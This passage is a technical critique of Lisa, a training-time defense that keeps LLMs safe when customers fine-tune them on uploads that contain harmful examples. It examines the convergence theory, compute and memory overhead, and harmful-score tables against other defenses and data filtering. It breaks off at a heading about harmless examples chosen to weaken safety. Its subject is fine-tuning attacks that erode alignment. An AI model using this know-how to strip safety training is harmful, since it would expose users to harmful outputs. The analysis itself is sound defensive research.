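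The condition ρ > L is still useful because it makes each state's penalized loss strictly convex, with a single minimum that gradient descent can find. With a smaller ρ, the loss may have several minima, and training would probably end in one near the checkpoint, which may not be the lowest. The theorem assumes exact minimization, which is then a poor description of the training.

The condition is hardly usable for choosing ρ, though. Huang and colleagues report no estimate of L for their models, so it is unknown whether their default of ρ = 1 meets the condition. A single L may not exist. In a LoRA adapter the loss depends on the product BA, and at B = 0, where adapters usually start, doubling A quadruples the curvature in B. No fixed L therefore covers all possible weights, although one may hold in a bounded region. OPT-2.7B, another of the models they test, uses an activation function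 whose slope jumps at zero, so its loss isn't L-smooth.

If the other constants stay fixed, the theorem's guaranteed rate is best at ρ = 2L and gets worse as ρ moves away from that value in either direction. The last column of the table above shows the effect of a large ρ, with 232 cycles needed at ρ = 100.

### Exact minimization and the missing K1 and K2

The theorem doesn't include the step counts K1 and K2, because it assumes that every state runs until it reaches the exact minimum of its penalized loss, however many steps that takes. But the proximal term was introduced to address a failure that occurs when the alignment state is much shorter than the user state. Since the theorem doesn't account for the length of either state, it can't explain that failure or show that the proximal term fixes it. The theorem also doesn't cover BSO itself, which has ρ = 0.

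In practice, alignment states are far from minimizing the loss exactly. With the default 100 steps and a batch size of 5, one alignment state uses 500 examples, or 5% of the alignment data. That is too few to find the minimum of a loss averaged over all 10,000 examples, and noise from the small batches would keep the weights moving even near the minimum.

The leftover error appears directly in the theorem's conclusion. Suppose the alignment state stops while its penalized loss still has gradient e₁, and the user state stops with gradient e₂. Repeating the first step of the proof gives

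∇f(w̃_{t+1}) + ∇h(w_{t+1}) = ρ(w_t − w_{t+1}) + e₁ + e₂.

Even if the weights settle into a regular cycle, the summed gradient stays at e₁ + e₂. In the one-weight example with ρ = 10 (well above L = 1), the 100/900 split and a learning rate of 0.001, the alignment state is too short to reach its minimum. The delivered weight settles at 0.62 instead of 0.524, and the summed gradient at 0.21 instead of zero. The theorem's conclusion fails here even though the example meets every condition except exact solving.

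A larger ρ pulls each subproblem's minimum closer to the checkpoint and speeds up the descent to that minimum. At the same learning rate, covering 99% of the distance takes about 2,300 steps with ρ = 1 and about 420 with ρ = 10. A strong penalty therefore brings a short alignment state (small K1) closer to the idealized method. This is a reasonable argument for the penalty, but it comes from the example, not the theorem.

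Attouch and colleagues also assume exact minimization. They call inexact versions more realistic but leave them to future research. A useful theorem for Lisa would give the errors e₁ and e₂ as functions of K1, K2, the learning rate and the batch noise, and show how the limit shifts when one state is less accurate than the other.

A simpler guarantee about drift does survive inexact solving. At the start of a state the penalty is zero. If the state ends with its penalized loss no higher than at the start, then

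‖w − c‖² ≤ (2/ρ) · (fall in that state's loss),

where c is the checkpoint. A state that lowers its loss by 0.5 can move the weights by at most 1 when ρ = 1, and by at most 0.32 when ρ = 10. This needs neither smoothness nor ρ > L, and it supports the claim that the penalty limits drift more directly than the convergence theorem does.

### Convergence and safety

Even a perfect convergence result would not show that the model is safe. A stationary point can be a minimum, a saddle point or a maximum. Plain fine-tuning can also converge to a stationary point of h and still produce the unsafe model that Lisa is meant to prevent.

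The theorem also treats f and h alike, so its conditions would still hold if the provider's alignment data consisted of harmful answers. Lisa's safety therefore depends on the contents of the two datasets and on how well low loss on the safety examples generalizes to new requests. That generalization was weak for the aligned Llama2-7B, and when the upload contains harmful examples, even the exact minimum of f + h isn't fully safe.

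The descent of D does limit how much safety a run can lose, but only loosely. At the aligned model w₀, D equals f(w₀) + h(w₀). Because D never rises under exact solving,

f(w̃_t) − f(w₀) ≤ h(w₀) − h(w_t).

The alignment loss at the end of an alignment state can therefore rise by no more than the user loss has fallen. On a harmless task that the model already does fairly well, the user loss has little room to fall, so the limit is tight. A well-aligned model gives harmful answers a low probability, so the user loss on a poisoned upload starts high and can fall a long way. This makes the limit loosest for poisoned uploads, which are the ones the defense exists to handle. The limit also applies to the weights before the last user state, not to the ones the customer receives.

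## Time, memory and data the method needs

Alternation and the proximal penalty both add work to every fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps of each method on a workstation with an H100 GPU:

| Method | Time for 1,000 steps (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 115.53 | 47.97 |
| VLGuard (mixing) | 122.34 | 48.48 |
| BSO | 119.22 | 50.85 |
| Lisa | 125.11 | 51.11 |

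Lisa takes 8.3% longer than plain fine-tuning and needs 3.14 GB more memory. At the default 100/900 split, only 900 of Lisa's 1,000 steps train on the customer's data, an important drawback that the 8.3% doesn't include.

### Where the extra seconds come from

BSO has no penalty and still takes 3.69 seconds longer than plain fine-tuning. The likely reason is that the safety answers are longer than SST2's one-word labels. If the timing used the default split, each of the 100 alignment steps took about 0.037 seconds longer than an ordinary step, which is roughly a third more. The time for VLGuard fits this explanation. If a sixth of its data consists of safety examples, the same surcharge predicts 6.2 extra seconds, and the measured difference is 6.8. (Huang and colleagues report no repeated timings, so the close match may be partly luck.)

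The penalty accounts for the other 5.89 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds per step. Its gradient, ρ(w − c), takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each trainable weight, and uses no training examples. Longer examples or larger batches therefore slow the rest of the step but don't affect the time spent on the penalty, which grows with the size of the adapter. Huang and colleagues conclude that the overhead doesn't grow with the amount of data. That is true of a single step, but a larger upload trained for the same number of epochs takes more steps, each adding about 6 milliseconds.

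Six milliseconds is a long time for so little arithmetic on an H100. Most of the delay may come from starting many tiny operations, because a LoRA adapter consists of a hundred or more small matrices and the code probably processes them one at a time. Storing the adapter's weights as one long vector should reduce the delay.

### The checkpoint is too small to explain the memory

With the penalty, the method uses 3.14 GB more memory than plain fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues attribute to storing the switching checkpoint. But BSO, which doesn't need a checkpoint, already uses 2.88 GB more than plain fine-tuning, so the penalty and its checkpoint together account for only 0.26 GB.

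The adapter's size is also evidence against their explanation. Developers often adapt two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, which gives about 4.2 million trainable numbers at rank 8. Adapting all seven large matrices in each layer gives about 20 million. At four bytes per number, the adapter's checkpoint takes 17 to 80 megabytes, so 3.14 GB would hold at least 39 copies of it.

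Long safety examples better explain Lisa's higher peak memory. Training has to keep intermediate results for every token in a batch until it has computed the gradient, so the batch with the most tokens sets the peak. In *Antibody* (2026), plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B peaks at 40.10 GB and Lisa at 53.87 GB. The model's initial alignment, which uses only safety data, peaks at 53.68 GB, so a GPU that can align the model needs at most 0.19 GB more to run Lisa.

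The figure for VLGuard doesn't fit so well, since it also trains on safety examples but needs only 0.51 GB more than plain fine-tuning. Its sample of 1,000 may contain fewer very long examples, but that is a guess. A provider short of memory can cap the length of the safety examples, or split each alignment batch into smaller parts and add up their gradients.

The checkpoint takes more memory when the provider trains all the weights. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026), peak memory on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is 29.4 GB for Lisa and 23.7 GB for mixing in safety data. The 5.7 GB difference is close to the size of a complete 16-bit copy of the model, which suggests that these runs used full fine-tuning and kept the whole checkpoint on the GPU.

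### The extra steps

If the customer's data is to receive as many steps as under plain fine-tuning, the run needs K1/K2 additional alignment steps for every user step. With Lisa's measured time per step, the total time relative to plain fine-tuning is

1.083 · (1 + K1/K2).

For a job with 20,000 user steps on the H100, this gives:

| Method and split | Total steps | Time | Relative to plain fine-tuning |
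|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20,000 | 39 min | 1.00 |
| Lisa, 100/900 | 22,222 | 46 min | 1.20 |
| Lisa, 300/700 | 28,571 | 60 min | 1.55 |
| Lisa, 500/500 | 40,000 | 83 min | 2.17 |
| Lisa, 900/100 | 200,000 | 7 h | 10.83 |

The formula probably underestimates the ratio for the last three rows. It uses the average time per step at 100/900, but if alignment steps take a third longer than user steps, the average rises with K1. At 500/500 the ratio would then be about 2.4 instead of 2.17.

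Huang and colleagues don't state whether their experiments fixed the total number of steps or the number of user steps, although the 1000/0 run suggests a fixed total. They chose 1,000 safety examples for VLGuard to keep its computation equal to Lisa's, but adding those to a 5,000-example upload gives 24,000 steps over 20 epochs, which matches neither a total of 20,000 nor 22,222.

The timings in *Antibody* suggest that its runs used a fixed total number of steps. Lisa and plain fine-tuning both take 0.26 hours. Adding one alignment step for every nine customer-data steps would have raised Lisa's time to about 0.29 hours. With a fixed total, Lisa avoids the extra time by training on customer data for 10% fewer steps when it alternates 100 alignment steps with 900 customer-data steps, and for half as many when it alternates 500 with 500. The reduction hardly matters for sentiment labels, but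 it could lower accuracy on a harder task.

### Measurements on other hardware

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured Lisa on A6000 GPUs. It added 2.2 hours to a 14.5-hour fine-tuning job on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 3.1 hours to a 19.5-hour job on a 9-billion-parameter model. Both increases are between 15% and 16%, about midway between the 8.3% per step and the 20% that the formula gives for equal user steps. Memory use with LoRA rose only from 28.3 to 29.1 GB on the smaller model, and from 46.7 to 48.2 GB on the larger one.

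Without LoRA, Tan and colleagues found that memory use rose from 68.4 to 71.6 GB on the 7-billion-parameter model. A 16-bit copy of that model takes about 13 GB, so their code can't have kept a complete 16-bit checkpoint in the memory they counted. The memory needed for the checkpoint evidently depends a good deal on the implementation.

The total memory that Lisa adds also varies widely. On 7-billion-parameter models, Tan and colleagues measured an extra 0.8 GB with LoRA, while *Antibody* reports almost 14 GB, so a provider should measure it on its own system.

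Lisa is one of the less computationally demanding defenses that act during training. Tan and colleagues found that Panacea, which needs several forward and backward passes per update, takes 3.34 times as much computation in total as plain fine-tuning. SAP, the method proposed in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), takes about 2.5 times as long per step and uses less than 2% more memory.

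Mixing comes closer to alternating in speed, and measurements differ on which is faster. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes mixing methods as having significant computational overhead and presents Lisa as the alternative. But in Huang and colleagues' timings, VLGuard, a mixing method, is slightly faster per step than Lisa. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* reports the reverse, with mixing taking 2.98 seconds per step and Lisa 2.71. The difference in speed probably depends more on the length and number of safety examples the provider uses than on whether it mixes or alternates.

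### A budget for 1,000 requests

Suppose that a provider receives 1,000 requests, each the size of the default job, and runs them on H100s at the measured speeds:

| Method | GPU-hours | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 642 | 0 |
| Lisa, 100/900, same total steps | 695 | 53 |
| Lisa, 100/900, same user steps | 772 | 130 |
| VLGuard, 1,000 examples added to each upload | 816 | 174 |
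| Lisa, 500/500, same user steps | 1,390 | 748 |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, Lisa at 100/900 with the same number of user steps adds about $390 to the whole batch, or 39 cents per job. An even split adds about $2,200. For jobs this small, an extra 39 cents each is unlikely to determine whether a provider adopts the method. But the proportions stay the same for larger jobs, and a fifth more computing time on a large model is a considerable expense.

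A defense applied once, before any customer arrives, adds computing time only once, however many jobs follow. Aligning the model takes 30 passes over 10,000 examples in batches of five, which is 60,000 steps, or about 2.5 hours at the estimated 0.152 seconds per step. If a one-time defense such as Vaccine doubled this time, it would add 2.5 hours in total. Lisa adds about 0.13 hours to each job, so it would add more time than Vaccine after about 20 jobs.

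Huang and colleagues say this recurring overhead is their main concern about Lisa. They believe a defense in the alignment stage is preferable "from a system and security perspective", although they expect it to be technically harder. Comparing the overhead of the two kinds of defense is only fair if they protect the model about equally well.

Antibody lengthens the one-time alignment stage from 1.00 to 5.81 hours, and its defense during fine-tuning adds 0.20 hours to each run. Those 0.20 hours are more than three quarters of the 0.26 hours that plain fine-tuning takes, though *Antibody* presents the addition as minimal. Over 1,000 jobs, the per-run addition comes to 200 GPU-hours, far more than the extra time for alignment.

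Tan and colleagues' method restores safety after fine-tuning, while compressing the model to lower numerical precision, a step that many providers take anyway. This repair takes 1.4 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, however long the fine-tuning lasted. Lisa adds about 15% to the fine-tuning time on the same hardware, so it adds less time than the repair only when fine-tuning takes less than about nine hours.

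### Safety data and control of the training loop

Lisa needs safety examples for every fine-tuning job. At 100 alignment steps for every 900 user steps, a run with 20,000 user steps takes about 2,200 alignment steps and draws about 11,000 safety examples, a little more than one pass through Huang and colleagues' alignment data. With an even split, the same number of user steps would require ten passes through that data.

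A provider that aligned the model itself already has safety data and can reuse it at no extra cost. A cloud company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model usually doesn't have that developer's safety data and has to build its own. Tan and colleagues cite the price of good safety annotations as a reason to prefer their method, which needs harmful instructions but no written safe answers.

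Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a smaller safety set in *SafeGrad*, giving every defense that needs alignment data, including Lisa, only 100 examples. With 100 steps per alignment state and their batch size of ten, the model would see each example ten times in a single state and could easily memorize the answers. Their own method gets more out of each example by training the model to match the original aligned model's probabilities for every possible next token. A provider could use the same loss in Lisa's alignment state, but would also have to run the original model on those batches.

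A developer's safety data may also be in the wrong form for Lisa. Lisa trains on prompts with a single desired answer, but many developers align their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons between answers. Huang and colleagues didn't test Lisa on models aligned this way.

The provider also has to control the training loop, as a company that runs its own training code does. A business that customizes a model through another company's service normally controls only the data it uploads and a few settings, so it can't change the loop. It can still mix safety examples into that data.

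The timing and memory measurements all come from research experiments, so they aren't evidence that any commercial provider alternates between safety data and customer data. AWS's documentation for its Nova models describes a different remedy for forgetting, merging the fine-tuned weights with earlier ones after training. AWS recommends this to customers who want to keep general capabilities or skills from previous rounds of fine-tuning. The default gives the fine-tuned model a weight of 1.0, so customers must lower it to get any benefit. Merging adds no training steps and needs no safety data but, like a fixed anchor, it also holds back harmless changes that the customer's task needs.

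## Results at different shares of harmful data

How much safety Lisa adds in return for its extra computing time depends on how much of the upload is harmful. Huang and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama2-7B, using uploads of 5,000 examples for the SST2 sentiment task. BSO and Lisa both ran at the 100/900 split, and Lisa used ρ = 1. The harmful scores were:

| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
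|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 53.0 |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| BSO | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 |

Fine-tuning accuracy (%) on the same runs was:

| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 95.30 | 95.30 | 94.95 | 95.76 | 95.30 |
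| Vaccine | 95.30 | 93.92 | 94.27 | 94.50 | 94.38 |
| VLGuard | 95.64 | 94.72 | 95.18 | 95.64 | 95.53 |
| BSO | 95.53 | 94.72 | 95.18 | 95.30 | 95.18 |
| Lisa | 95.07 | 95.18 | 94.84 | 94.61 | 94.04 |

All the accuracies are within two points of each other, and the difference between any two has a standard error of about one point. So on this task, the methods differ mainly in their harmful scores.

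During the initial alignment, Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers despite the small disturbance to its layers' outputs that would raise the alignment loss most. It has the lowest score on clean data, but loses almost all of its advantage once 5% of the data is harmful.

VLGuard's scores are for mixing with only one amount of safety data, 1,000 examples. (The original version, in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), had 2,000 training images and also worked as a separate step after fine-tuning.) With that amount, mixing scores better than BSO whenever the upload contains harmful data, so Lisa's lead over mixing probably comes from the proximal term and not from alternation. Huang and colleagues didn't test mixing together with a proximal term, which would have been the natural way to check this.

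(BSO's scores of 46.0, 49.0 and 50.7 also appear in the earlier results for the 500/500 split, at exactly twice the harmful ratios. The accuracies differ, so this may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error.)

### How much of the added harm each method prevents

BSO, VLGuard and Lisa aren't meant to improve on the aligned model's starting score of 33.9, so a fairer measure is the share of the added harm that a method prevents:

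(plain fine-tuning's score − the method's score) / (plain fine-tuning's score − 33.9).

With 10% harmful data, plain fine-tuning adds 17.7 points to the starting score and Lisa adds 6.3. Lisa therefore prevents 11.4 of the 17.7 points, or 64%.

| Harmful ratio | Points added by plain fine-tuning | Prevented by BSO | Prevented by VLGuard | Prevented by Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2 | 20% | 47% | 82% |
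| 10% | 17.7 | 15% | 44% | 64% |
| 20% | 18.6 | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 30% | 19.7 | 15% | 22% | 51% |

VLGuard loses more than half of its effect between 5% and 30%. This is unsurprising, because its 1,000 safety examples outnumber the harmful ones by four to one at 5% but are outnumbered by three to two at 30%. Lisa holds up better, probably because its proximal term limits how far the weights move whatever the data contains. (Vaccine isn't in this table because its aligned model starts from a lower score, 28.5.)

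Even with 64% of the added harm prevented, the model is still unsafe. Its harmful score of 40.2 means that the moderation model flags about 402 of 1,000 answers. Huang and colleagues print three malicious prompts that only the model trained with Lisa answers harmlessly, including one about stealing a car engine. Such examples are easy to find when the methods' scores differ by several points, and they don't show how the model usually behaves.

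### Sampling error and repeated runs

With 10% harmful data, Lisa's score is 3.7 points lower than VLGuard's. If the two sets of 1,000 answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.402 · 0.598/1000 + 0.439 · 0.561/1000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The lead is thus about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally safe models would differ by at least this much roughly 9% of the time, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The same kind of calculation gives Lisa's 64% a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

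The standard error that assumes independent samples may be too large. If both models answered the same prompts, an unusually hard set would raise both scores, and this effect would partly cancel out in the difference. The standard error would then be about √(d/1000), where d is the share of prompts on which the moderation model flags exactly one of the two answers. It would fall to 1.4 points if d were 20%. Huang and colleagues don't report d, and their tables have no error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to quantify this kind of uncertainty when comparing language models.

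On the conference's checklist, Huang and colleagues answered yes to whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance, citing their hyperparameter analysis and experiments in different settings. The different settings help because Lisa scores lower than VLGuard at all four nonzero harmful ratios, by 5.4, 3.7, 4.8 and 5.7 points, which is much better evidence than any one of these gaps. But these experiments don't show how much a score would change if the same run were repeated with a different random seed.

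The paper accidentally repeats some measurements, and the results don't agree well. Plain fine-tuning with 10% harmful data scores 51.6 in the main comparison and 46.2 in a later experiment on filtering, although both are supposed to use the default settings. Prompt sampling alone would rarely produce a gap of 5.4 points. Plain fine-tuning also scores 6.0 to 7.1 points lower in the later experiment at 20%, 50% and 100% harmful data. Since the later scores are always lower, an unreported change in the setup is a more likely cause than chance. Lisa also scores about 3 points lower there, so its advantage at 10% shrinks from 11.4 points to 8.9.

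Scores vary even more between papers by the same group. With 1,000 user examples, 10% of them harmful, plain fine-tuning scores 55.2 in *Vaccine* and 44.7 in the Lisa experiments. VLGuard improves on plain fine-tuning by 0.8 points in *Vaccine* and by 5.0 in the Lisa experiments. The two setups differ in at least the length of the initial alignment (50 epochs versus 30) and the number of test prompts (500 versus 1,000). A five-point difference between experiments may be unrelated to the defense, so methods should be compared within a single experiment.

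### When most of the upload is harmful

Huang and colleagues also tested plain fine-tuning, Vaccine and Lisa on uploads that were at least half harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by the fine-tuning accuracy (%):

| Harmful ratio | Plain fine-tuning | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.2 / 90.94 | 51.4 / 81.88 | 44.4 / 88.65 |
| 70% | 51.7 / 89.33 | 52.5 / 67.78 | 45.1 / 89.11 |
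| 90% | 53.2 / 89.68 | 52.6 / 82.11 | 45.3 / 88.07 |
| 100% | 52.6 / 20.87 | 53.4 / 0.11 | 44.1 / 13.65 |

Lisa's score hardly changes above 30% harmful data. Even when every example is harmful, it prevents about 45% of the added harm.

When all the uploaded data is harmful, accuracy means little because the upload contains no customer task to learn. SST2 has two labels, so guessing would give about 50%. Scores far below that suggest that the models mostly fail to answer with a label.

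Plain fine-tuning levels off at a harmful score of about 53, even on purely harmful data, presumably because the moderation model doesn't flag many of the answers that a fully compliant model gives to these prompts. In practice, scores run from about 34, for the aligned model, to about 53, so a two-point error is about a tenth of that range. A score of 44 is roughly halfway between the aligned model and the worst result this test normally produces, even though fewer than half of the answers are flagged.

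### Smaller uploads

The number of examples matters as well as the harmful share. In the next experiment, the harmful share stays at 10% while the upload grows from 1,000 to 5,000 examples:

| Examples | Plain fine-tuning | Vaccine | VLGuard | BSO | Lisa | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 34.8 | 95.07 | 91.28 |
| 2,000 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.8 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 95.18 | 93.23 |
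| 3,000 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 35.4 | 95.41 | 94.01 |
| 4,000 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 95.53 | 94.61 |
| 5,000 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 94.95 | 94.84 |

Vaccine matches Lisa on the smallest upload, without extra work during the customer's run. Vaccine's advantage over plain fine-tuning shrinks from 10.1 points to 3.9 when the upload doubles, and disappears by 5,000 examples. A larger upload also means more training steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps.

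Lisa has the opposite weakness. It is almost as safe as the aligned model on uploads of up to 3,000 examples, but it loses 3.8 points of accuracy on the smallest upload, about three times the standard error of the difference. That run has only about 4,000 steps, or four cycles, so the proximal anchor can move only a few times. Lisa's accuracy catches up as the upload grows, but its harmful score also rises. The largest increase, 3.1 points, comes between 4,000 and 5,000 examples, so the score would probably keep rising with larger uploads.

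Combining this experiment with the one on harmful shares shows how far Lisa slows the damage. Across both, its harmful score rises fairly steadily with the number of harmful examples in the upload:

| Harmful examples | Upload size | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 34.8 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 51.0 | 34.9 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 51.6 | 40.2 |
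| 1,000 | 5,000 | 52.5 | 42.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 52.2 | 44.4 |

Plain fine-tuning reaches a score of about 44 with 100 harmful examples, whereas Lisa takes about 2,500 to reach the same score. A provider who expects a few hundred harmful examples per upload would therefore benefit a lot from Lisa. If an attacker controls the whole upload, Lisa still lowers the score by 8.5 points, but the model is far from safe.

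### Harder tasks and other models

The math problems in GSM8K are a harder test of Lisa's proximal term than SST2. Huang and colleagues trained three models on them for 50 epochs, or about 50,000 steps, with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by the percentage of 1,000 test problems that the model solved:

| Method | OPT-2.7B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.8 / 6.6 | 52.3 / 22.1 | 46.9 / 24.3 |
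| Vaccine | 51.4 / 6.7 | 49.6 / 19.1 | 41.1 / 8.9 |
| VLGuard | 49.2 / 7.1 | 48.9 / 21.5 | 46.1 / 22.8 |
| BSO | 48.0 / 7.4 | 48.0 / 23.0 | 43.4 / 23.4 |
| Lisa | 35.0 / 2.4 | 36.8 / 17.9 | 36.7 / 28.0 |

Lisa's lead in safety is much larger here than on SST2. It scores 9.4 to 14.2 points lower than VLGuard, far more than prompt sampling would explain. But it also loses accuracy on two of the three models, falling from 22.1% to 17.9% on Llama2 and from 6.6% to 2.4% on OPT. These drops of 4.2 percentage points amount to about a fifth of the problems that Llama2 could solve and almost two thirds of those that OPT could.

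The loss on OPT is more than four times its standard error. The loss on Llama2 is about 2.3 times its standard error, but it could be nearly twice as large, because Lisa scores only 14.3% in another of the paper's experiments in what should be the same setting. A customer who paid for a math model would notice either loss, even though the average over the three models falls only from 17.67% to 16.10%.

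That average would be lower without Mistral, whose accuracy is 3.7 points higher with Lisa than with plain fine-tuning. The proximal term may explain this gain by limiting overfitting during 50 passes over the same problems, but the gain is a little under two standard errors, so it may also be chance. The aligned Mistral has still lost some of its ability to learn math. Without the initial safety training, plain fine-tuning reaches 34.6%, 6.6 points higher than the aligned model reaches with Lisa.

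Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are less susceptible to harmful fine-tuning, because Mistral has the lowest score of the three models after plain fine-tuning. But they don't report the scores of the aligned OPT and Mistral models before customer training, so Mistral may have started from a lower score. Without these figures, readers also can't calculate what share of the added harm Lisa prevents in either model.

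Alternation also does better relative to mixing on math than on SST2. On math, BSO has a slightly lower harmful score and slightly higher accuracy than VLGuard on all three models. Without a proximal term, whether alternation or mixing works better seems to depend on the task.

Mistral was also the model for a comparison across tasks. AGNEWS is a news-classification task. AlpacaEval consists of general instructions, and its accuracy figure is the percentage of answers that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The cells again give harmful score and accuracy:

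| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Vaccine | VLGuard | BSO | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 51.2 / 93.92 | 46.3 / 81.77 | 43.9 / 95.18 | 45.9 / 95.53 | 39.8 / 95.99 |
| AGNEWS | 52.4 / 91.90 | 48.6 / 85.70 | 43.9 / 90.00 | 47.8 / 91.20 | 40.5 / 89.60 |
| GSM8K | 46.9 / 24.30 | 41.1 / 8.90 | 46.1 / 22.80 | 43.4 / 23.40 | 36.7 / 28.00 |
| AlpacaEval | 38.5 / 45.63 | 33.0 / 10.68 | 37.5 / 43.27 | 37.4 / 41.75 | 33.1 / 41.35 |

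On average, Lisa's harmful score is 9.72 points lower than plain fine-tuning's, though the paper's text incorrectly gives the difference as 11.17 points. Lisa's average accuracy is 63.74%, close to plain fine-tuning's 63.94%, because a gain on GSM8K offsets losses on AGNEWS and AlpacaEval.

AlpacaEval is the closest of the four tasks to what a chat customer would want, but it has the weakest evidence. The upload contained only 700 examples and the test only 122 prompts, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of more than 6 points. Lisa's loss of 4.3 points could be due to chance, or the real loss could be twice as large.

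Vaccine loses accuracy on every task with Mistral, including 35 points on AlpacaEval. *Vaccine* reports much smaller losses on OPT, Llama2 and Vicuna (another 7-billion-parameter model), and shows that accuracy falls as the artificial disturbance gets stronger. The disturbance may therefore have been too strong for Mistral. Huang and colleagues don't mention retuning its strength for that model, so the Mistral figures probably understate how well Vaccine can perform.

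### Adding Vaccine to Lisa

Vaccine and Lisa act at different stages, so a provider can use both. On Llama2 and SST2, the combination gave these harmful scores:

| Harmful ratio | Vaccine alone | Lisa alone | Vaccine and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.6 | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| 5% | 48.5 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
| 10% | 52.7 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| 20% | 53.5 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| Average | 46.86 | 39.58 | 32.86 |

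The combination of Vaccine and Lisa averages 14.0 points lower than Vaccine alone (the paper's text has 23%, which doesn't match the table) and 6.7 points lower than Lisa alone. Its accuracy averages 93.97%, compared with 94.75% for Lisa alone.

Most of the improvement over Lisa alone comes from starting with a safer model. Vaccine's aligned model scores 28.5 before customer training, 5.4 points lower than the ordinary aligned model. Averaged over the five uploads, customer training with Lisa adds 4.4 points to Vaccine's starting score and 5.7 to the ordinary one, so Vaccine makes the model only slightly more resistant during a Lisa run. Lisa also preserves much of Vaccine's initial advantage, which plain fine-tuning would erase.

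This suggests that a provider should improve the initial alignment before tuning Lisa further. Other ways of making the aligned model safer might combine with Lisa just as well. Vaccine roughly doubles the length of the alignment stage, which runs only once. Vaccine's poor accuracy on Mistral is a reason to test the combination on each new model first, since Huang and colleagues tried it only on Llama2 with SST2.

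### Adding a data filter

Removing harmful examples before training is a more obvious precaution. Huang and colleagues ran the BeaverTails moderation model over the upload and trained on whatever it let through. The filter's miss rate of 7.71% gives an estimate of how many examples remain and what share of them is harmful, assuming that it removes no harmless ones:

| Harmful ratio before filtering | Examples left (estimate) | Harmful share left (estimate) | Plain, no filter | Lisa, no filter | Filter and plain | Filter and Lisa |
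|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,539 | 0.8% | 46.2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 4,077 | 1.9% | 46.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 33.7 |
| 50% | 2,693 | 7.2% | 46.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| 80% | 1,308 | 24% | 45.4 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 35.5 |
| 100% | 386 | 100% | 45.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 33.8 |
| Average | | | 45.92 | 39.92 | 39.08 | 34.18 |

The filter alone does about as well as Lisa alone on average, and it needs no change to the training loop. With both together, the harmful score stays within two points of the aligned model's 33.9 at every share of harmful data tested.

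Lisa helps more when more harmful data gets through the filter. At a harmful ratio of 10%, Lisa lowers the filtered score by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. At 50% and 80%, it lowers the score by 7.5 and 7.7 points. A provider whose customers upload mostly clean data, and whose filter works as well as this one, may gain little from adding Lisa.

The drop from 43.2 to 37.2 for filtered plain fine-tuning at a ratio of 100% looks odd, since all the examples left after filtering are harmful. The run may have been too short to undo the alignment fully, because twenty passes over the estimated 386 remaining examples take only about 1,500 steps.

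The experiment probably overstates how well the filter works, because the same moderation system filters the data and grades the final model. A model trained on harmful examples that the system failed to flag may give harmful answers that the system also fails to flag. Grading with a second moderation model, trained on other data, would be more reliable. The filter may also miss more than 7.71% of the harmful examples in a real customer's data, because that data won't come from BeaverTails.

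Huang and colleagues also combine safety and accuracy into one number, the harmonic mean of the accuracy and 100 minus the harmful score. By this measure, the filter averages 70.33 with Lisa and 68.32 with plain fine-tuning. But these averages include the uploads with no SST2 data, which contain no customer task for the accuracy (30.25% with Lisa and 36.47% without it) to reflect. Excluding those uploads increases Lisa's lead from 2.0 to about 3.7. Setting a minimum accuracy and then comparing harmful scores is safer, because a combined number can hide poor performance on the customer's task.

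### Harmless examples chosen to weaken safety

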